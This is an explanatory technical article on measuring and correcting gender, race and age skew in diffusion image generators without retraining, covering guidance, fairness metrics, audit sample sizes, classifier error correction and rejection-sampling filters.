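# Correcting demographic skew in diffusion image generators without retraining

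## How a diffusion model produces a demographic skew and where a system can intervene

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing a little estimated noise at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released generators dating from 2022, works this way, as do many later systems. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" does not specify the person's gender, race or age, and over many images these traits come out very unevenly. When Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, prompted four generations of Stable Diffusion for engineers, 96 to 97% of the pictures showed a man.

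Perceived gender is an attribute, and "women" is one of its groups. A group's share is the fraction of generated images that depict it. A generator has a demographic skew when its group shares are far from the target distribution, which is the set of shares its operator wants. The target shares need not be equal. Operators can retrain the generator to change its shares, but retraining is expensive, and customers of a closed system cannot do it. The alternatives leave the generator's weights unchanged and intervene at some point between the prompt and the finished image.

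### From prompt to picture

First, a network called the text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, the prompt embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. The denoising network receives the prompt only as these vectors, which are the same at every step.

Next the system draws the starting noise, an array of random numbers that can be reproduced by reusing the same integer seed. In most text-to-image models this array is much smaller than the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the denoising into a compressed latent space and used a separate decoder to then expand the result into pixels in a single pass. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a 64×64×4 latent for a 256×256 colour image,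 which has a twelfth as many numbers as the image.

Sampling is a loop. At each step, the network takes the current array, the position in the schedule and the prompt embedding, and estimates the noise in the array. The sampler subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the cleaner array back into the network. Gupta and Brown used 30 steps.

Developers train the network to do this by adding known amounts of noise to captioned images and penalizing the squared error of its estimate. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that the trained model approximates the distribution of its training data. The penalty doesn't depend on the share of images showing each demographic group, so if most pictures captioned with some occupation show men, an accurate approximation will mostly produce images of men for that occupation.

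Some samplers add fresh noise at every step. Others, such as the widely used DDIM, do not, so the starting noise fully determines the image for a given prompt and settings. With these samplers, a group's share is the fraction of possible starting noises that produce a picture of that group. If 97 of 100 starting noises produce a male engineer, one way to correct the skew is to search for noises like the other three.

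### Classifier-free guidance

A network that merely receives the embedding tends to follow the prompt loosely. Most text-to-image models therefore strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they blank out the condition (here, the caption) for a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and with the null prompt, an empty one. At each sampling step the network makes both estimates and the sampler combines them. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives, the combined estimate is

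ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) ]

where x is the current noisy array, c the prompt embedding, ∅ the null prompt and s the guidance scale. The first term on the right is the estimate without a prompt, which leads towards some plausible image or other. The bracket holds the change that the prompt makes to the estimate, and s sets how many times over the sampler applies that change. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the null-prompt terms cancel and only the estimate with the prompt remains. Above 1 the sampler overshoots that estimate in the same direction, and Gupta and Brown ran all four of their Stable Diffusion models at 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x, ∅), so their w equals s − 1. Anyone comparing settings between papers has to watch for that offset.

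The overshoot can be roughly interpreted as reweighting images. If both estimates were exact, guidance would reweight images by p(c | x) raised to the power w, where p(c | x) is the probability of the prompt given the image. This would favour images that clearly match the prompt over atypical ones. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's outputs need not match any actual classifier, but they did find that samples get better and vary less as guidance increases. Demographic variety can shrink too, so a higher guidance scale can increase the skew.

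FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight generator from Black Forest Labs, samples without this two-estimate guidance by default (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *FAIRFLOW*, 2026). In that setting, a correction that edits the null prompt has no null-prompt estimate to change.

### Inside the denoising network

Some corrections act inside the network, so they depend on its design. The older standard design is the U-Net, which shrinks the array layer by layer to a narrow middle and then expands it again, while skip connections carry detail from the shrinking layers to the expanding ones. Text enters a U-Net through cross-attention. In Rombach and colleagues' version, each position in the image computes weights over the prompt's vectors and takes in the weighted mixture.

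Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, named the activations at the narrowest layer h-space. They found that the same shift in h-space has much the same effect on different images, that a larger shift makes a larger change, and that the effect is consistent across sampling steps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) identifies directions in h-space for gender and age, and swapping the h-space activations of two portraits swaps the gender without changing the backgrounds. This is close to the control that someone correcting a skew would want, but it is incomplete because not all information passes through the middle of the network, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* points out.

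Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer that works on patches of the latent and lacks the U-Net's narrow middle. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a multimodal variant, in which text vectors and image patches go through the same attention computation and alter one another. Chen and colleagues argue that methods built on h-space or cross-attention maps do not carry over to such models, and most published corrections date from the U-Net period.

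*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proposes the middle-to-deep self-attention layers as the transformer's counterpart to h-space. To find layers where a system could intervene, Chen and colleagues ran the same seed with two prompts that differed only in a demographic word, copied a single layer's activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the image changed. In FLUX.1-dev, the influence peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the most influential layers were different and less sharply separated from the rest, so it seems an operator has to repeat the search for each new model.

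### How large the skew is, and where it comes from

In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) examined how far the training data explains the skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5, now a historical model. They compared the model's output with LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection of captioned images that underlies it. For each of about 150 occupations, they generated 250 portraits with the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation. They then used CLIP to find the LAION images that matched the same sentence, 1.83 million in all, and used the face classifier FairFace to label the people in both sets as male or female.

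Friedrich and colleagues counted a skew as reflected if the share of women in the generated portraits was within 4 percentage points of the share in LAION. Outside that range, they counted the skew as amplified if the generated share was further from parity than LAION's, and as reduced if it was closer. For example, if LAION showed 30% women in an occupation, a generated share of 15% would count as amplified, 28% as reflected and 40% as reduced. The generator amplified the skew for 56% of the occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%.

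The 56% figure is uncertain because, with 250 images, the sampling error on a share near one half is about 6 points either way. That exceeds the 4-point tolerance, so some occupations would probably change category on a second run. The baseline may also lean towards the stereotype, because CLIP selected the LAION images, and the same audit found that CLIP places pictures of men closer to science and engineering and pictures of women closer to the arts and caregiving. If so, the audit would understate the amplification. Friedrich and colleagues do not attribute the amplification to any one component, since the data, the training objective and the CLIP encoder all interact.

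The gender skew in Stable Diffusion did not shrink steadily in later versions. Gupta and Brown generated 2,000 images with each of four versions, covering 20 occupations, half of them historically female. Men made up 77.0% of the people in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Averaged over the occupations, women's share was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than US labour statistics would suggest. One author checked the gender classifier on only 50 images and agreed with it on 48, but the classifier would have to mislabel women as men far more often than the reverse to produce a skew this large.

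Commercial products from 2025 also have strong defaults, but not all of them skew in the same direction. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent four prompts, including "a person, photorealistic", to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 400 times each.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, all four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
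| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| Classified as white, all four prompts | 95.9% | 96.9% |

Balestri used the public interfaces with default settings. The figures therefore describe whole products, including any hidden prompt rewriting, and leave open whether either product is a diffusion model. They are still a reason not to assume that the default person is male, because an operator who did so and added women to every prompt would have pushed Gemini's output further from balance.

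### Where a correction can act

An operator can intervene at five points to shift the demographic shares of the output without changing the model's weights: the prompt, its embedding, the starting noise, the sampling steps and the finished image. Which of these an operator can use depends first on how much access they have to the system.

Anyone who can send text to a generator can add or replace words in the prompt first, so this method also works on closed products. The result depends on how the generator responds to wording, which can be erratic, as the gap between "a human being" and "someone" in GPT Image 1.5 illustrates.

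To alter the prompt embedding, an operator needs either an interface that accepts embedding vectors in place of text or a copy of the pipeline to run. The operator does not need access to the internals of the denoising network. The same access also allows changes to the null prompt's embedding, which enters at the same place. The edit may lose some of its effect in transformers with joint attention. Chen and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 3, the text features of a neutral occupation prompt drift early in the run towards those of a prompt that names the stereotyped group.

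To shape the starting noise, the operator has to be able to pass it in as an array. Some interfaces accept only a seed number, which lets the operator choose among noises but not modify one. Methods that improve the noise by backpropagating gradients through the network also require access to the model's internals.

Changing the sampling steps always requires access to the model's internals while it runs. The lightest methods only recombine noise estimates, much as guidance does. For example, Fair Diffusion, a correction built by Friedrich and colleagues, adds a term to the guidance formula. Other methods shift the activations in h-space or in selected transformer layers. Still others need gradients from an attribute classifier, a model that labels images with perceived groups, and computing those gradients takes memory and time for every image. In practice, these methods are available to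 providers and to people who run open-weight models themselves.

Once the decoder has produced the picture, an operator again needs only the public interface. The operator can label the images with a classifier, discard some and generate more, or pass them to an editing model. Discarding is inefficient when the wanted group is rare. At a share of 3%, it takes about 33 images on average to get one from that group.

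Corrections that change the generator's weights appear below only for comparison. Shen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model towards chosen shares, including an age split of 75% young and 25% old. Chen and colleagues object that such corrections need another round of optimisation for every new target. The distinction between corrections that retrain the generator and those that don't is slightly blurred, because some methods require training but leave the generator's weights unchanged. Shen and colleagues also cut the gender skew considerably by learning just five vectors to place in front of the prompt, and some corrections to embeddings and activations rely on similar small learned additions.

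## Setting a target and measuring the skew

An operator must decide what share of the images each demographic group should have before correcting the skew, because the correction methods do not settle this. For example, in *Debias Anything*, d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) present a method that steers a batch of images towards whatever proportions the operator specifies. They acknowledge that the method does not determine which proportions are fair, and that it can set a group's share to zero as well as to one half.

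### Equal shares, real-world shares or no correction

Most research aims for equal shares of each demographic group. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, call a generator fair on gender if it produces men and women with equal probability. The main argument for this target is that a prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" gives no reason to prefer either. The target also requires no outside data, so an operator can apply it to any prompt.

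What counts as equal depends on the list of groups. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, d'Audiffret and colleagues use four racial groups, so equal shares would make 25% of the people white. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) use five in *FairImagen*, which lowers the share to 20%. For age, d'Audiffret and colleagues divide people into 0–19, 20–59 and 60 or over, with a target of one third each. A generator that met this target would draw a third of its doctors and firefighters as children or teenagers.

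The main alternative is to match labour or population statistics, which Gupta and Brown used as the benchmark in their audit. If women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 3% of the generator's images of it, a statistical target would raise their share of the images to 20%. This would remove the generator's exaggeration but keep the real imbalance. It suits uses where viewers take the pictures as information, such as an illustrated report on the workforce. The objections are that it carries the effects of past exclusion into new images, that a service with users worldwide has to choose which country's statistics to match, and that no statistics exist for most prompts that aren't about jobs.

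Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, cite evidence that images from these generators shift people's beliefs about real-world distributions. This common argument for correction is a reason not to exaggerate a stereotype, but it does not clearly favor either of these two targets. Viewers would also learn from an equal target, and might come to believe that half of all firefighters are women. Whether that is a harm or a benefit depends on whether the operator wants the images to describe the world or to widen people's idea of who could do the job.

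Sometimes the output should be left alone because the prompt already implies a group. Fu and colleagues tested "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", and they count a correction as a failure if it puts women in these roles. The clearest case is a prompt that names the group explicitly, such as "four male doctors". Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön concede that their method would still vary the doctors' gender, and they suggest using a prompt parser to switch the correction off.

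It is hard to decide which prompts to exempt from correction. A king is male by definition, but medieval blacksmiths were only usually male, as firefighters are today. An operator who exempts blacksmiths on historical grounds is applying a statistical target to that prompt. It seems cleaner to exempt only prompts whose wording specifies the group, and to choose between equal and real-world shares for all others.

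### Combinations of attributes

Balancing gender and race separately can leave their combinations unbalanced. Suppose a generator produces 50 white men and 50 Black women. Half the people are women and half are Black, so the set passes any audit that checks one attribute at a time, but it contains no Black men or white women. Setting equal shares for all four combinations also balances gender and race individually.

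Some corrections have the same gap. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) corrects two attributes at once by adding one steering term for each. Each term pulls only its own attribute towards 50:50, so the 100 images just described would satisfy both. Fu and colleagues instead treat every combination as its own group, so two genders and three races make six groups. The drawback is that the number of groups multiplies with each added attribute. Two genders, four races and three age bands make 24 groups, each with an equal share of about 4%, and an audit needs many images to measure shares that small.

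A collection of group pictures can be demographically balanced even when the people within each picture are alike. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated 4,500 images of two to four people with FLUX.1-dev, and without correction a single racial group made up 81% of the faces. They then applied Embedding Arithmetic, which adds one demographic vector to the prompt embedding for the whole image. This brought each of the four racial groups to within 6 percentage points of 25% across the collection. But average variety within an image fell from 0.52 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 (everyone belongs to the same race-and-gender group) to 1 (everyone belongs to a different one). An operator whose users ask for teams or crowds therefore needs a target for each image as well as for the collection.

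### Converting published scores into shares

Papers usually compress the gap between measured and target shares into one number. The most common is the fairness discrepancy (FD), the straight-line distance between the two sets of shares:

FD = √( Σ (pᵢ − tᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the measured share of group i and tᵢ is its target share. With two groups and an equal target, this reduces to FD = √2 · |p − ½|, where p is either group's share. An FD of 0.20 means p is 0.14 away from one half, a split of about 64 to 36. FD reaches its maximum, 0.71, when everyone belongs to one group.

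Fu and colleagues use a normalized score that runs the other way, from 0 when only one group appears to 1 when all groups are equal. With k groups it is

score = 1 − Σ |pᵢ − 1/k| / ( 2 (1 − 1/k) )

which for two groups becomes 1 − 2 · |p − ½|. FairImagen, their correction to the prompt embedding, scores 0.56 on gender, which corresponds to 72 to 28. For two groups the score also equals 1 − √2 · FD, so results on the two scales can be compared directly.

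| Split between two groups | FD | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 64 to 36 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 72 to 28 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 97 to 3 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 100 to 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

With more than two groups, different sets of group shares can give the same FD. An FD of 0.20 over four races could mean 42% for one group and 19% for each of the others, or 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. The shares themselves are needed to identify which groups are underrepresented.

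Neither number shows the direction of the skew. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan et al., 2025) tested a correction called DeCoDi, which steers sampling away from a description of the overrepresented group. The generated nurses were 99.5% female before correction and 87% male after it. FD improved from 0.70 to 0.52, although the correction had replaced one strong skew with another.

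Most published FDs also use an equal target, so a generator that exactly matched an occupation with 20% women would score 0.42, which looks poor. The formula works for any target, and Parihar and colleagues used it with a target of 20% women and 80% men. Their correction reduced the FD from 0.48 to 0.17, which corresponds to about 32% women if the generator was still producing too many women.

The measured skew also depends on how p is computed. Some papers give each image one label and count the labels. Parihar and colleagues instead average the classifier's probabilities, so a face rated 70% likely to be a woman adds 0.7 to the women and 0.3 to the men. The two methods can give very different results. Parihar and colleagues and d'Audiffret and colleagues measured the same uncorrected face generator, which takes no prompt and was trained on a collection of celebrity photos called CelebA-HQ.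 For eyeglasses, Parihar and colleagues report an FD of 0.25, which means 32% of people have glasses. D'Audiffret and colleagues, who counted labels and corrected for classifier error, report 0.67, which means 3%. The lower share is much more believable because only about 5% of the photos in CelebA-HQ show glasses. The classifiers differed too, but it seems that averaging probabilities can make a skew look far milder than it is.

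### One prompt or many

The FD for a set of prompts can be calculated by averaging the FD of each prompt or by pooling all the images, which lets opposite skews cancel. D'Audiffret and colleagues cite earlier measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which nearly all nurses and receptionists were women, while women made up 1 to 16% of firefighters and 4 to 58% of doctors, depending on the prompt's wording. Suppose all nurses and receptionists are women, along with 6% of firefighters and 30% of doctors. Pooling equal numbers of images from the four jobs gives 59% women and a low FD of 0.13, while averaging the four separate FDs gives 0.58.

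Averaging is the better choice, but it can also hide differences between occupations. *Debias Anything* reduced the average gender FD for these four occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.56 to 0.20. An FD of 0.20 corresponds to a split of 64 to 36, but the correction brought doctors (51% women) and firefighters (57%) close to balance while leaving much of the skew in nurses (71%) and receptionists (77%).

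Fu and colleagues generated 12 images for each of 100 test occupations, and their scores look like averages over prompts. The uncorrected model, a version of Stable Diffusion 3, scored 0.17 on gender. If that score came from pooling all the images, 92% of the people would be of one gender, even though the occupations include jobs that generators usually give to women. Gupta and Brown's pool of Stable Diffusion 3 images, which was 70% men, would score 0.60. Scoring each prompt separately would explain the low figure if some occupations skewed strongly toward men and others strongly toward women.

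Small changes in wording can also change the measured skew. Teo and colleagues had people label Stable Diffusion images and found 23% women for "A photo with the face of one person" but 55% for "A photo with the face of a person". An audit that used thousands of images from a single wording would measure the skew for that wording very precisely, but the result might be wrong for a similar one. It is safer to spread the images over several phrasings that users type and report the share for each phrasing separately.

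### How many images an audit needs

A measured share varies from one set of random seeds to the next. For n independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( p (1 − p) / n )

When the split is nearly even, a sample of 100 images gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 600 images, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400. These sample sizes are for one prompt and one generator. If an operator measures the output with 600 images before a correction and another 600 after it, the difference between the two shares has a margin of nearly 6 points.

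Combinations of attributes need a smaller margin of error because each group's share is smaller. If eight race-and-gender groups should each have 12.5%, about 260 images give a 4-point margin, but that is about a third of each group's share. A 2-point margin takes about 1,050 images.

Small samples also bias FD and the normalized score, because both penalize every departure from balance, including those due to chance. A perfectly fair generator that picks each person's gender with equal probability will produce six men and six women in only 23% of 12-image samples. A seven-to-five split scores 0.83 and an eight-to-four split scores 0.67, and over many prompts the generator averages about 0.77.

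If Fu and colleagues computed the score prompt by prompt, a correction that made every image an independent fair draw would have an expected score of 0.77, not 1. This bias is largest near balance and very small for strong skews. At a true split of 72 to 28, it lowers the expected score by only about 0.01, so FairImagen's 0.56 still indicates a substantial skew. But the bias favours methods that assign exactly six images to each gender over methods that correct each image independently, even if both would give users the same shares in the long run.

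The effect is small with 500 images. A set of 500 independent fair draws would have an FD of about 0.025 on average, so the 0.021 that d'Audiffret and colleagues report for doctors is as close to zero as could be expected from their test.

### Errors of the attribute classifier

A classifier that mislabels one group more often than another biases the measured share, and using more images does not remove that bias. Suppose it correctly labels 98% of men but only 80% of women. In a balanced set, it would label 41% of the images as women, 40% correctly and 1% wrongly. It would report 50% only if the true share were about 62%, so an operator who adjusted a correction until this classifier showed an even split would overshoot by about 12 points.

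The same arithmetic can be run backwards, and this is the core of the correction that Teo and colleagues propose under the name CLEAM (classifier error-aware measurement). Write a for the classifier's accuracy on women, b for its accuracy on men and m for the share of women it reports. Then

m = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

and solving for the true share p gives

p = ( m − (1 − b) ) / ( a + b − 1 )

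In the example, this is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 0.62. CLEAM applies the formula to the average over many batches of images and to its confidence interval.

To test this, Teo and colleagues hired crowd workers to label about 9,000 generated faces from each of two GANs, an older type of image generator, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They measured the classifiers' accuracy on real photos. The table shows the share of women in four of their gender tests.

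| Images and classifier | Hand labels | Classifier alone | With CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (a GAN), ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person", CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

Teo and colleagues state errors relative to the true share, so a 4.98% error on a share of 64.2% is only about 3 percentage points. CLEAM reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62% for StyleGAN2 with ResNet-18, and reduced the average error over four Stable Diffusion prompts from 5.75% to 0.44%. The error was serious with VGG-16, however, which recognised 80% of women and 92% of men and made a set with 64% women look nearly balanced.

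Teo and colleagues warn that some published improvements, of 0.3 to 2.4%, are smaller than the errors they measured. Those improvements may still be valid. If the same classifier measures the output before and after a correction, its errors push both figures in the same direction, so the better result will still look better when both are far from the target. Near the target, the worse result can look better. With the classifier from the example above, a generator that produces 50% women is measured at 41%, while one that produces 62% women is measured at 50%.

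CLEAM's division by 0.78 also magnifies the sampling error, so a 4-point margin takes nearly 1,000 images instead of 600. The result also depends on knowing the classifier's accuracies well. If the classifier recognised 75% or 85% of women instead of 80%, the same reading of 50% would mean 66% or 58% women. Teo and colleagues tested only attributes with two values. For four races, an operator would need to know how often the classifier mistakes each race for each of the others. D'Audiffret and colleagues left their race figures uncorrected because they had no labels for measuring the classifier's accuracy.

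A race classifier can be much less accurate for some groups than for others if its training data are unbalanced. Parihar and colleagues deliberately trained one on 10,000 white and 1,000 Black faces. It correctly classified at least 99% of white people of either gender, but only 76% of Black women and 70% of Black men. In a set with equal numbers of each group, it would label about 37% of the faces as Black. Training on a balanced set raised the accuracy for both Black women and Black men to 91%. An auditor therefore needs the accuracy for each group, because a single overall figure is of little use.

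Classifier error may also explain a low score in *FairImagen*. As a reference point, Fu and colleagues named a gender in every prompt, with equal numbers of women and men. This should score 1 if the generator follows the prompts and the classifier, DeepFace, labels every face correctly, but it scored 0.73. The generator may have ignored the gender in some prompts, but a classifier that missed 27% of the women and none of the men would also produce that score. Either way, 0.73 is a more realistic ceiling than 1 for the other methods in that comparison.

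Errors of this kind do further harm when a system uses the classifier to decide which images to keep, because they then affect the output as well as the measurement of it.

### Perceived groups, human raters and model judges

A generated person has no gender identity or ancestry to check a classifier's label against. A classifier's accuracy measures how often it agrees with people who labeled pictures by appearance, so all the shares here are of perceived groups. Teo and colleagues note that the human labels used to train classifiers may contain biased notions of a group.

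The lists of groups also leave people out. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use two genders and four races, explaining that classifiers are reliable for these groups and existing datasets label them, although broader spectra exist. An auditor using such a list cannot discover that nonbinary people never appear in the output, because the classifier assigns every face to a listed group and the shares still add up to 100%.

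Averaging classifier probabilities can also hide ambiguous faces. A hundred faces each rated 50% male and 50% female have an FD of zero, the same as fifty clear men and fifty clear women. Fu and colleagues found that removing gender information from the prompt embedding can produce overly neutral people, such as a man who looks feminine, and they add noise to counteract this. Counting the faces the classifier is unsure about would reveal the problem.

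A vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, can be used instead of a trained classifier. Kupssinskü and colleagues compared one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, with two human raters. They generated 1,200 images of nurses, firefighters and CEOs with SDXL, half of them with the DeCoDi correction. The raters saw the images one at a time in random order without knowing which were corrected. The table shows how often each pair among GPT-4o and the two raters chose the same label for the attribute that DeCoDi was meant to change.

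| Images and attribute | GPT-4o and rater 1 | GPT-4o and rater 2 | Rater 1 and rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, gender, original | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nurses, gender, corrected | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Firefighters, race, original | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Firefighters, race, corrected | 63% | 59% | 74% |
| CEOs, age, original | 24% | 67% | 50% |
| CEOs, age, corrected | 80% | 95% | 83% |

Kupssinskü and colleagues found a significant difference between GPT-4o's labels and a human rater's in 5 of 12 comparisons. These were both of the comparisons for race on the corrected firefighter images and three of the four for age. Their abstract nevertheless describes GPT-4o's labels as not significantly different from human ones. The other seven comparisons don't prove that GPT-4o and human raters are interchangeable, because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

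The high agreement on the original nurses is also weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because 99.5% of them were female and a judge that always answered "female" would have done about as well. For the corrected nurses, always answering "male" would have agreed with the raters about 87% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha avoids this problem by correcting for the agreement expected from chance. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used it when they asked 65 people which of two images showed more diverse people. They got 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

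The rows for race are the most troubling. All three judges agreed on 96% of the original firefighters, most of whom were white, but after the correction even the two humans agreed on only 74%. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the correction produced faces with mixed features. A newer model might agree with human raters more often than GPT-4o did, but it could not resolve disagreement among the humans. For CLEAM, accuracies measured on ordinary photos may therefore not hold for corrected images, which are the ones an operator wants to measure.

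Having people label a random sample of the corrected output shows how accurate the classifier is. If its accuracy on women is near 80%, about 250 images that people perceive as women would be enough to measure it to within 5 percentage points. The other groups need samples of their own. At least two people should label each image, so that the operator can see how often they disagree. The two raters agreed on the apparent age of only half of the original CEO images, so differences of a few points in apparent age between methods mean very little.

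## Selecting and editing finished images

The correction that is simplest to describe needs only finished images: generate more than needed, label each one with an attribute classifier, and keep a selection with the target shares. If nothing but the group decides which images stay, the ideal result is

p*(x) = Σ q(a) · p(x | a)

The sum runs over the groups a, q(a) is a group's target share, and p(x | a) is the probability of image x among the generator's images of that group. The selection changes how often each group appears but not the mix of images within each group. If most of the generator's women engineers wear hard hats, most of the women in the selection will too.

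This formula is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced in 1957 for revising beliefs. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule gives the distribution closest to the original, by a standard information measure, among all those with the target shares. This makes it a natural benchmark for any correction meant to change only the shares.

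### How many images a filter discards

Rejection sampling selects images so that each one belongs to group a with exactly the target probability q(a). Let p(a) be the group's share of the raw output, and let M be the largest ratio q(a)/p(a) across all groups. The filter keeps each image from group a with probability (q(a)/p(a)) / M, so it keeps every image from the group with the largest ratio. The probability that a draw comes from group a and is kept is therefore p(a) · q(a) / (p(a) · M) = q(a)/M. Because the target shares sum to 1, the filter keeps any given draw with probability 1/M, and each kept image takes M draws on average.

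If 8% of the generated images show women and the target is an equal split, the ratio of target share to generated share is 0.5/0.08 = 6.25 for women and 0.5/0.92 = 0.54 for men. The filter keeps all the women and about 9% of the men, so each kept image takes 6.25 draws on average. With 1% women, each kept image takes 50 draws, and with none, the filter cannot reach the target. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) shows that no filter can meet the target exactly with fewer draws on average.

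This filter requires the raw shares, which an operator facing a new prompt does not know. The operator can instead pick a group at random according to the target and generate images until one from that group appears. A single finished image then takes Σ q(a)/p(a) generated images on average, or 6.8 in the example with 8% women. The number of extra images is small with two groups but grows with the number of groups. A generator that already produced 16 groups equally often would need an average of 16 generated images for each one kept, although it had no skew to correct. Larger orders reduce this waste. Jiang and colleagues show that if the system first picks the groups for the whole order and then generates until it can fill them all, the average number per finished image approaches M as the order grows.

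Real systems also need a limit on the number of draws. If 8% of the generated images show women and the limit is 20 draws, about 19% of the searches for a woman would fail. If the system returned a man after each failed search, women would make up 41% of the output instead of 50%.

Jiang and colleagues also offer versions that stop early and accept an approximate match. In a simulation with eight groups, these needed only about 2 draws per kept image, while an exact match needs about 4.7 in large sets. However, stopping early leaves the groups that most need correction short of their targets, which the paper's summary score does not show. The rarest group made up 3% of the raw output and had a target of 14%, but with two draws per kept image it can fill only about 6% of the selection.

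### What selection cannot supply

To test the method on current generators, Jiang and colleagues asked for headshots of people working in medicine and sorted them into 16 groups by gender, age (young or old) and race. In 1,000 images generated from a neutral prompt by HiDream-O1-Image, an open-weight model, only three of the groups appeared, all of them young women. The other 13 groups may have true shares above zero, but a group absent from 1,000 images probably has a share below 0.3%, and raising that to one sixteenth would require generating more than 20 images for each one kept.

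Filtering became practical once each prompt named the desired group, because all 16 groups then appeared in the images. Selecting sets of 50 took about 3 draws per kept image for HiDream and Qwen-Image-2512, and about 5 for FLUX.2-dev. For pictures of three people, only 62% of HiDream's images showed any of the eight acceptable mixes, even when the prompt specified the mix, and selection took about 12 draws per kept image.

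Selection also preserves any flaws in the images within each group. Jiang and colleagues ran a face-recognition network on pairs of these headshots. When both images came from the same group, the network classified them as the same person in 95% of HiDream's pairs, 83% of Qwen's and under 4% of FLUX's. A HiDream selection split evenly across 16 groups could therefore contain few more than 16 distinct faces.

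Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, measured a milder form of the problem. They used rejection sampling to adjust the gender shares in the output of two diffusion models trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photos. They compared precision (how much of the output resembles real photos) and recall (how much of the variety of real photos the output covers) for images of men and women. Precision differed by about 2 points and recall by more than 4, although the gender shares were on target.

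### Errors in the filter's classifier

A filter is much more sensitive to classifier errors than an audit is. Suppose 8% of the images show women and the classifier is 95% accurate on both groups. Out of 1,000 images, it correctly labels 76 of the 80 women but also labels 46 of the 920 men as women, so only 62% of the images labeled "woman" show a woman. If a filter keeps equal numbers of each label, the selected images will be 50% women according to the labels, but only about 31% will actually show women.

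| Women in the raw output | Draws per kept image with a perfect classifier | Women delivered when a 95% accurate filter reports 50% | Women if the filter keeps only the label "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 46% | 89% |
| 8% | 6.25 | 31% | 62% |
| 1% | 50 | 8% | 16% |

The values in the last column limit how far selection can correct the skew. If women make up less than 5% of the raw output, selecting images by this classifier's labels cannot produce an equal split, because men would outnumber women even among the images labeled as women.

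Above that point, the operator can compensate by aiming for a different share of labels. Jiang and colleagues derive this adjustment for any number of groups. In the 8% example, 80% of the kept images should have the label "woman" to deliver 50% women, which requires generating 6.6 images for each one kept. Calculating the adjustment requires both the raw shares and the classifier's accuracy on generated images.

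Checking the result requires human labels or a classifier that makes different mistakes. The same classifier gives 50%, and so does CLEAM, the correction for classifier error, if the auditor enters the original accuracy of 95%. That accuracy no longer holds because the filter has concentrated the classifier's mistakes in the selection, where 27% of the men are labeled "woman". These men tend to have features the classifier associates with women, so the errors also change the mix of images within each label.

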